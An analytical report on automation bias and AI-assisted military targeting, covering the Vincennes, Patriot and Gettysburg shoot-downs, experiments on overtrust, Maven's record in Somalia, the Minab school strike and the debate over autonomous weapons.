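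Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and hadn't answered the ship's warnings. If Crowe was right, a better display might not have saved the flight. The crew had first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", and regional instructions called for a similar label on every track that began in Iran. Crist ordered those instructions corrected.

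The cost of that assumption depends on who might be on board. Suppose an attack would kill 30 sailors, and the aircraft, if it isn't attacking, is an airliner carrying 290 people. If every life counts equally and the ship's missile is certain to work, firing saves lives on average only when the probability of an attack is above

$$\frac{290}{290+30} \approx 0.91$$

If the only alternative is a friendly fighter with a crew of two, the figure is about 6 percent. But Crowe wrote that the captain had to treat a possibly hostile aircraft as he would an F-14. That rule does not count the passengers who would die if the guess is wrong.

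The crew's mistaken picture of the aircraft also persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The investigation contradicted all three claims.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified both aircraft, and the crews didn't correct the error.

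The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The Tornado had met the software's criteria for such a missile when it began its descent. Those criteria covered many missiles from around the world, but investigators thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic query, probably because its identification equipment had lost power without warning the airmen.

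The battery crew had about one minute to decide, and it fired. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so it seems a little unfair to call this a bias. The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew also had few ways to check. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. It had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft were using. (The board lists "autonomous" operation among eight contributory factors, but by that it means a battery working on its own, not a weapon that fires without a person.)

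In the second shoot-down, a Patriot battery fired at a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, gives no decision time for that crew, and the full report is classified. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

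Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for every missile. With up to 60 batteries tracking those aircraft, at least one misclassification was likely even if the error rate was very low. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18 percent of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, which matches two out of eleven.

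The Defense Science Board blamed the identification equipment, poor links between air-defence systems, and a "largely automatic" operating method that was poorly suited to that war. It recommended giving operators more control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army acknowledged that exercises had already shown too few positive identifications of aircraft. Even so, the British board found that the crew's training hadn't focused on false alarms.

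### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The two airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet.

Automation contributed mainly by failing to supply information. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the data link between ships and aircraft was down for about three hours that evening. The identification equipment had been faulty for weeks. The ship's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, had the two jets marked "unknown" instead of "friendly", and mistook them for anti-ship missiles. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the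 equipment was working, along with distractions. In the public findings, they don't blame automatic firing or any machine learning component, though the Navy redacted many of the conclusions.

The mistake was easy to understand because Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking, and the carrier's group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The delay that followed was much harder to excuse. After someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the officer on watch for the group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

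U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, weak cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the naval term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake.

### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers can measure how often people defer to a machine by running experiments that give people the same task with different advice. They can't learn this from accidents, because nobody knows what the same crew would have done without the machine.

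Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience with AI were slightly averse to the software's advice, people with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect of experience levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task also affected participants' responses, as did whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

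If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them trust the software more without helping them spot its errors. But the experiment measured people's existing knowledge and didn't assign them to training, so those who had chosen to learn about AI may have differed in other ways.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested several hundred participants on simulated drone strikes. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one image had been marked and decide whether to fire at it. A robot agreed or disagreed with each choice at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

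A simple calculation shows how useless advice can lower accuracy. Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time, receives random advice that disagrees with them half the time, and gives way in 60 percent of disagreements. Most of the answers they reverse were right to begin with, so their accuracy falls to 58 percent. If the advice were right 95 percent of the time, deferring to it would improve the same person's results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people yield under uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether a real targeting tool would do net harm.

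The participants in both tasks weren't air-defence crews, lacked months of practice with the system, and couldn't get anyone killed. They also had no reason to fear missing a threat, a fear that weighed heavily on the crews in 1988 and 2003. Experience and responsibility might make serving personnel more sceptical of the system, or their training might make them more obedient to it. The published figures from the US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments don't settle this, because they compare plans made by people with plans made by software and don't measure how many of the software's errors people caught.

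### How much attention can one reviewer give?

If one person receives N proposals an hour and spends a fraction a of the hour reviewing them, the average time for each is

$$t = \frac{3600\,a}{N} \text{ seconds}$$

| Proposals an hour | Reviewing all 60 minutes | Reviewing 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 7 minutes 30 seconds |
| 20 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 60 | 1 minute | 45 seconds |
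| 180 | 20 seconds | 15 seconds |

(Twenty seconds is the time that one Israeli officer reported spending on each target in Gaza.)

Averages understate the delays a reviewer faces, because proposals tend to arrive in bursts. Suppose a careful check takes five minutes on average, so that one person can complete at most 12 an hour. In the standard queueing model, with random arrivals and varying check times, a proposal takes an average of 60/(12 − N) minutes from arrival to the end of its review, where N is the number of proposals arriving per hour. That is 10 minutes with six proposals an hour, 30 with ten, and 60 with eleven. At twelve, the backlog keeps growing.

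A truck may have driven away within an hour, so a commander facing that backlog has a strong reason to ask for shorter checks. More staff would also help. Sixty proposals an hour need 300 minutes of checking, which seven reviewers can do if each spends 45 minutes of the hour on it.

The same arithmetic suggests that the pace of the Iran war did not by itself rule out careful review. The reported 340 targets a day come to about 14 an hour, and two reviewers on duty at all times could give each one five minutes. But the number of reviewers needed depends on how many proposals the software makes. If it made ten for every strike, the same five-minute check would take 16 reviewers. In five minutes, a reviewer can notice that a truck is parked outside a school but can seldom establish who owns it.

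### What a supervisor needs besides time

Extra time helps little if the operator can only keep looking at the same screen. The crew that fired on the Tornado needed a source that didn't depend on its broken transponder, such as the flight plan or another unit's view of the sky. On the Vincennes, the adviser could have read the accurate altitude at a glance, but he relied on colleagues he trusted. Crowe recommended a display that showed the captain the altitude trend, which would have made checking depend less on anyone's initiative.

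A supervisor also has to be able to refuse. All these crews had that authority on paper. Captain Rogers used it when he held fire at 20 miles, but doctrine and training pushed the Patriot crew toward firing. In a targeting cell, a reviewer has an incentive to approve if every refusal needs a written justification while approval takes one click, or if superiors count targets per shift. Making both choices equally easy takes almost no effort.

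Operators need to know a system's weaknesses in enough detail to act on them. The Patriot crew would have had a reason to wait if they had been told that an aircraft with a dead transponder, descending towards the base, can look like an anti-radiation missile. A general warning that the software can make mistakes isn't much help. A psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s wrote in a 2017 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve. Training has to be repeated for every new crew, unlike a fix to the code.

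Armed forces could measure whether their supervisors catch errors. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A force could similarly mix known false targets with valid ones in a training stream. If a reviewer caught 30 out of 40 false targets, the reviewer's true detection rate would plausibly lie between about 60 and 86 percent. Testers would have to make the planted errors rare, since people who expect one in every ten proposals will look harder than people who haven't seen one for a month.

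### When there is no time to ask

Some raids leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Suppose twenty rockets appear at once, each 40 seconds from impact. An operator who needs 10 seconds to judge each one can assess only four before they all land. The Defense Science Board criticized Patriot's automatic operation in 2003 but accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require automatic operation.

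People also make mistakes, and they make more under stress. The false report that the airliner was descending came from the Vincennes's crew, not from a machine. Software that compared the crew's spoken reports with the radar track could have sounded a warning within a second. On the Gettysburg, an automatic alert that the identification equipment had failed might have helped more than another officer. So human control isn't always the safe option, and some of the most promising uses of automation would have the machine check the person.

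A crew that can't approve each shot can still decide when to allow automatic fire. It can limit automatic fire to a sector or a range of altitudes, and switch it off when many friendly or civilian aircraft are in the area. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft as well as repairs to the identification system. Measures like these let people make decisions before a raid, when they have time to think. They can still fail if conditions change and nobody updates the settings.

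The argument from speed is also much weaker for attack, because a building will usually still be there in an hour. A launcher about to fire is an exception, but for most other targets the urgency comes from the pace the attacking force has set for itself.

### The dispute in Washington

At a hearing on military AI held by a human rights body of the US House of Representatives on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The accident record supports them on this point, since people were in control of the weapons on the Vincennes, at the Patriot battery that hit the Tornado and on the Gettysburg.

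The hearing was less useful for testing the other side's argument. The witness list in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) has speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, but nobody from the Pentagon. A week later, Briseño's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (2026) reported a letter from Democratic lawmakers who feared that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

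Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, had made its case in May, telling a Senate subcommittee that the 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he cited lessons from Iran and a planned space-based interceptor, which might hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. Waiting for approval could leave too little time for such an interception. That doesn't justify less supervision of every autonomous weapon, and Michael himself said that policy would have to account for different levels of risk.

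*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy but objects to extending that case from tightly limited air defence to ground operations and cities. The group argues that learned software behaves unpredictably in conditions unlike its training. The Patriot case adds to that worry because the system's classification rules failed in a war they didn't fit, even though engineers had written criteria that an investigator could read afterwards.

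*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) says that AI targeting tools overload their users and lead them to trust the output too much. Both claims are plausible, but the article offers no measurements of either effect. Hehir also raises a problem that would make such measurements difficult. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. By contrast, investigators of the 1988 Vincennes incident could use the ship's tapes to reconstruct every button the console operators had pressed.

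## Has AI-assisted targeting reduced civilian harm in practice?

There is no good public evidence that AI-assisted targeting has reduced civilian harm, and only weak evidence that it has increased harm. In Somalia, civilian deaths rose after the US military introduced AI targeting software, but the US had loosened its strike rules a few months earlier. In Iran, US missiles destroyed a school that a military database still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the software seems to have passed along the database's error.

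### The argument that AI spares civilians

Many civilians die in strikes because the attackers did not notice them or mistook them for fighters. Software that recognises objects more reliably, or checks more records than a person has time to read, should prevent some of these deaths.

The most detailed version of this argument comes from CNA, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the US Navy. *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* describes an analysis of more than 2,000 real incidents, which found 12 pathways to civilian harm and concluded that AI could at least partly mitigate all of them. CNA (2022) looked for uses of AI at each stage of an operation and found many, often with techniques already used for other problems. It also warned that no solution would eliminate civilian harm.

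Studying past strikes that went wrong is a good way to find out where software might help, but it doesn't measure how many deaths the software would prevent in use. Because those strikes used older methods, studying them also can't reveal mistakes that the software might introduce, such as drawing attention to a harmless vehicle that people would have ignored.

A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, that the company's Maven technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the two organizations' joint investigation by the news site Bot Mutiny, quotes part of this reply. The quoted part contains no measurements.

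Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Researchers can calculate crashes per mile for a company's self-driving cars and for human drivers, but nobody outside the military can make the equivalent calculation for strikes.

### How well does Maven recognise objects?

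In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that its accuracy in desert can fall below 30 percent. Bot Mutiny, citing Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that the first generation of models did no better than 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and at times scored below 10 percent.

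These figures describe early models, and Maven may be much more accurate now. They also don't measure danger to civilians. An error may mean that the software missed a tank, which puts no civilian at risk. Mistaking a bus for a tank is far more dangerous, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often that happens.

Better recognition can even lead to a strike that would not otherwise have happened. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation that draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed. The commander on the ground ordered an attack on it.

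Barakat, a farm labourer, told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection increased civilian harm because nobody established who was inside.

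### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare strikes that used the software with similar strikes that didn't, but similar strikes are hard to find. If commanders use Maven mostly for moving vehicles and older methods mostly for isolated depots, the Maven strikes could kill more civilians even if the software reduces harm. One solution would be to introduce the software in some units a year before others that fight under the same rules, and compare the change in civilian harm between the two groups.

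Researchers would also need to count harm both per strike and in total, because a rise in the number of strikes can outweigh a fall in the harm from each one. Supporters could then correctly cite the lower harm per strike, while critics correctly cite the higher total. Even the total wouldn't show whether civilians as a whole were better off, because the extra strikes may also have protected some of them, for example by destroying launchers aimed at a town.

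The third requirement is a record of which strikes involved the software and what it was used for. Without that record, researchers can only compare the periods before and after the software was introduced, and other things may have changed between them.

Detecting a small effect also takes a lot of data. Suppose the software cut the share of strikes that harm civilians from one in seven to one in ten. Researchers would need data on about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. Few campaigns are that large, and investigators often can't reach the strike sites in the largest ones.

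### Maven in Somalia

The best-known attempt to measure Maven's effect is *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which Namir Shabibi published with Airwars and The Intercept on 18 November 2026. According to Manson, the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts.

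| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes that harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

The third row and the ratios are calculated from the counts. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 from the higher number of deaths per strike.

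The first of these changes is clear, but the second could be due to chance. If the true share of harmful strikes had not changed, samples this small would still produce a gap this wide about one time in four. The minimum counts also depend on how thoroughly people looked for deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The second period therefore spans a change in who collected the data, and a more thorough collector would find more deaths even if the strikes were no more harmful.

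### Could looser strike rules explain the rise?

In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed an Obama-era rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants, though the White House would neither confirm nor deny the change. Shabibi's article acknowledges all of this, and also that officers further down the chain of command could now approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

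Looser rules can explain both parts of the rise. They permit more strikes, and the additional strikes raise the average harm per strike because they carry more risk to civilians.

The timing supports this explanation. A January 2018 report by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, preserved in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, recorded at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's number. Maven reached Somalia near the end of Trump's first year, so most of the increase came before Maven was in use there.

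The number of strikes has also varied more with the president than with the software in use. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 air strikes in Somalia in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 under Joe Biden. Strikes there fell by about three quarters under Biden, while Maven was spreading through the US military. There were at least 190 more in the first part of Trump's second term.

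Still, Maven may have contributed. It is meant to find more targets faster, and looser rules let a force strike more of the targets it finds. Shabibi's first period, before Maven, includes time under both strict and looser rules. A better comparison would divide the four years into three periods: strict rules without Maven, looser rules without Maven (March to December 2017), and looser rules with Maven. Comparing the last two would remove most of the effect of the rule change.

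The apparent change in civilian harm per strike can reverse when the starting date of the comparison changes. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives Airwars totals of 67 US actions and at least 59 civilian deaths before Trump took office, and 276 actions and at least 134 deaths under him. Total deaths more than doubled, as in Shabibi's comparison, but the minimum number of deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49. These figures aren't evidence that Maven helped, because the dividing line is Trump's inauguration.

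Airwars' totals also depend on how strong the evidence must be. Its standing estimate for declared or likely US actions in Somalia since 2007 has a minimum of 91 civilian deaths, fewer than the 104 that Shabibi gives for four years alone. The larger figure presumably includes strikes that Airwars attributes to the United States with less confidence.

Shabibi's most defensible conclusion is that the Somali data contain no sign of Maven reducing harm. Any such effect should have been easier to see in Somalia, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. A large reduction in harm per strike should have shown up in the counts unless the looser rules cancelled it out, which they may have done.

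### Two campaigns in Yemen

The US campaigns against the Houthis in Yemen in 2024 and 2025 are another reason not to credit or blame the software for a change in the death toll. The 2024 strikes, some carried out with Britain, mainly targeted launchers, radars and weapons stores to stop attacks on ships. The campaign that began in March 2025 also targeted Houthi leaders and the fuel port of Ras Isa, which put more civilians within range of the bombs.

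Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in the 52-day US campaign in Yemen in 2025. It counted at least 258 from all earlier US actions there, going back to 2002.

Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports a similar difference from a wider analysis of Airwars data on 884 operations in the four countries. Operations in the first months of Trump's second term killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any president studied. The investigators linked the toll to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders could accept.

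US Central Command ran both Yemen campaigns, and its chief technology officer was already publicly praising Maven in February 2024. Maven's introduction therefore can't explain the difference between the campaigns, although the command may have relied on it more heavily in 2025. The choice of targets is a more obvious explanation.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In March, Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. The exact toll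 is uncertain, but in both accounts most of the dead were children.

The school stood on land that had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that the wall separating the school from the compound was built between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti.

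The main US targeting database still classed the site as a military facility. One intelligence analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but recorded them in a separate system that didn't feed the database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing a New York Times report, says that the targeting staff used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. An image from 2019 should have shown the playground, so either the imagery was older than reported or someone misread it. The 2015 US rules on damage estimates called for imagery no more than 90 days old.

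### Human error or AI error?

In March, the first detailed accounts blamed people. Former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the compound had probably been on a target list US staff had compiled over decades. They said analysts had missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare old and new images for changes. But a reviewer normally requests such a comparison only after noticing something odd, and it's unclear whether anyone did.

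By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry were saying that Central Command staff had loaded the school, still labelled as a military site, into the Maven Smart System, and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars now took several minutes. Some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

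Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing indicated its software was at fault. The officials and the company can both be right, because software can work as its contract requires while its users assume it also performs a check the contract doesn't require.

The public evidence for each possible failure differs.

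| Possible failure | Public evidence at Minab | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The software labelled a civilian building as military | None | Better recognition |
| The software used a wrong label from the database | Consistent accounts from officials | Correct the record and check its age |
| The pace left people too little time to check | Officials' accounts of compressed planning | More time or more reviewers |
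| People assumed the software had checked | Officials' accounts | Assign the check to a named person or tool |

None of these accounts describes Maven misclassifying the school as a barracks. A more accurate classifier would therefore not have prevented the strike unless someone had used it to check the database.

The missiles might have hit the school even without Maven. Outdated target data led to civilian deaths long before machine learning was used in targeting. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because military databases still had the embassy at its old address. The Minab site was also a fixed target that had been on file for years, and planners didn't need computer vision to find it.

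Striking faster does produce more of these errors, though. Suppose one in every 1,000 entries on a target list is really a school or clinic. A force that strikes 100 targets on the first day has about a 10 percent chance of hitting at least one school or clinic, while a force that strikes 1,000 from an equally accurate list has about a 63 percent chance. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

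The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* makes the related argument that faster identification leaves less time to verify targets. Whether it does depends on how a force uses the time it saves. Staff who finish a target list in minutes instead of hours could spend the rest of the time looking for mistakes. At Minab, according to the officials, the administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, so the time went into striking more targets. People chose that pace, and Maven made it easier to achieve.

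None of the civilian-harm staff who remained after the Pentagon's cuts reviewed the school, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times notes that one might not have raised questions about the site.

After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. This is the best evidence for the optimistic view in this case, because it suggests software can find old errors that people miss. But it comes from a single unnamed source, who did not say how many flags were correct or how many bad targets the features missed.

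### Congress, the Pentagon and the United Nations

In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about strikes on schools, hospitals and other public places. Among other questions, they asked what role, if any, AI had played (quoted in TechFinitive's *Is the military’s use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*).

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had ordered an investigation and promised Congress transparency in May. But The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The next day, Trump told Fox News he didn't think anybody would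 ever be able to say what had happened.

In September the Pentagon still had not published the report, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. Public information about the inquiry therefore comes from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to emphasise staffing cuts or software over their own command's mistakes. Their account describes several different failures, which makes it more believable than one that blamed a single cause, but outsiders cannot check it against the documents.

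The only published official finding is from a UN fact-finding mission. It concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission said the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the school's status, and that this went beyond negligence. The report isn't binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, and said only Iran had committed war crimes.

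The mission's legal conclusion doesn't depend on whether AI was involved. If the commanders failed to verify the target, a software fault would not excuse them.

### A strike in Iraq that nobody can classify

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three US troops in Jordan. In the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, stepped outside after hearing noise overhead. A missile hit a parked car and killed him, and his brother said it took two days to gather his remains.

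Later that month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to identify where there might be threats. Airwars describes this as the first such public statement about individual US strikes. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night, and it sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

If AI helped to select the car, al-Rawi would be the first civilian any military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike. A Central Command spokesperson first told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore described.

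The second answer undermines the first, because finding no indication of AI means very little if investigators can't tell which strikes used it. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to select the target.

Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the answer implied the military wasn't keeping a record of its targeting assessments (*AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, 2026). That is a reasonable suspicion, but Maven may instead store the relevant logs where the people who investigate civilian deaths can't access them, or those people may not know how to match the logs to a strike. The family gets no answer in either case, though the second problem would be much easier to fix.

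Even a complete log might not be enough to establish that AI caused the death. Central Command told The Independent that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the collateral damage estimate. Al-Rawi was standing near the target when the missile hit. If the car was a lawful target, correct identification by Maven would not have saved him, though a smaller weapon or someone seeing him in the street in time could have. If the car was the wrong one, investigators would need to know whether the software had proposed it and whether an analyst had independent grounds for accepting it.

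### Why missing records leave both claims unproved

Suppose a force carries out 200 strikes, half of them with the software, and 30 of the 200 harm civilians. If 10 of those 30 used the software, the harm rate is 10 percent with it and 20 percent without it. If 20 did, the rates are reversed. An outside monitor such as Airwars can establish the totals of 200 and 30, but they are the same in both cases. More careful work at the strike sites would improve the death count but would not show which case is true.

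The few disclosures may not be representative. Moore described Maven as a success months before the military acknowledged any civilian death from that night. A book revealed Maven's part in the Barisha attack seven years later. If officials mention AI when a strike goes well but say they can't tell whether it was used when a strike goes badly, the public record will make the software look safer than it is. Critics can introduce the opposite bias by assuming that AI was involved in any bad strike in a war where it was used, as some people did in the days after Minab.

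Lives saved are even harder to count. If Maven shows an analyst that a building is a clinic and the analyst drops it from the target list, no strike takes place and no monitor hears about it. A force could have spared hundreds of people this way. To support a claim that AI reduced civilian harm, the force would have to record each proposed target that people rejected, with the reason, and let someone outside the programme check a random sample. Some of those targets may have come from the software itself, and rejecting them wouldn't count as a benefit.

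Just Security's *Investigating Misconduct in War Is Already Difficult* asks how investigators would determine responsibility when an algorithm has informed a decision to strike. They would need to know what the software proposed, which version was running, and what data it used and how old the data were. They would also need to know what the reviewer checked and changed, how long the review took, and how many casualties the staff expected. A targeting platform could store most of this automatically, since the work already passes through it.

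The record of who died matters just as much, and in Somalia it has become less complete. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*, on the site Antiwar.com, reports that the command no longer shares casualty information or its assessments of civilian harm. Al-Shabaab restricts internet use in the areas it controls, and the Somali government has cracked down on critical journalists. Repeating Shabibi's comparison for the strikes of 2025 and 2026 could therefore show fewer deaths only because fewer were reported.

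## Should machines make these decisions, and what have states agreed?

States agree that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with these weapons. A conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a plan for two more years of work on an international instrument and no decision on whether it would be binding. The positions governments took there draw on four arguments that a roboticist, two philosophers and a law professor set out between 2007 and 2013.

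### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines might eventually behave better in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He says a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait for clearer evidence where a soldier would shoot first. It also feels no anger after a friend's death, and it can combine reports from more sensors than a person can follow. A robot working beside soldiers could report crimes that it recorded. Arkin adds that machines could avoid scenario fulfilment, the error that medical experts suspected on the Vincennes.

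His evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10 percent of the soldiers and Marines surveyed said they had mistreated civilians, and fewer than half agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

The best reply to Arkin is that several of these advantages come from taking the crew out of danger. A remotely piloted drone also does this, and a person can still decide whether it fires. His argument therefore supports uncrewed weapons more strongly than autonomous ones, except where jamming cuts the link or a person has no time to respond.

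Fear and anger are also not the only causes of wrongful deaths. At Minab, the known error was in a database. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic added in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that emotions can protect civilians, since compassion may stop a soldier from shooting. A machine would follow an unlawful rule as reliably as a lawful one.

Tests could in principle settle Arkin's claim, and he has backed a moratorium on these weapons, rather than a ban, while the question is open. So far there is no good public evidence that autonomous weapons spare more civilians than soldiers do.

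### Who answers for a death that nobody chose?

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, bases *Killer Robots* (2007) on the principle that a force may fight only in ways that allow someone to be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered.

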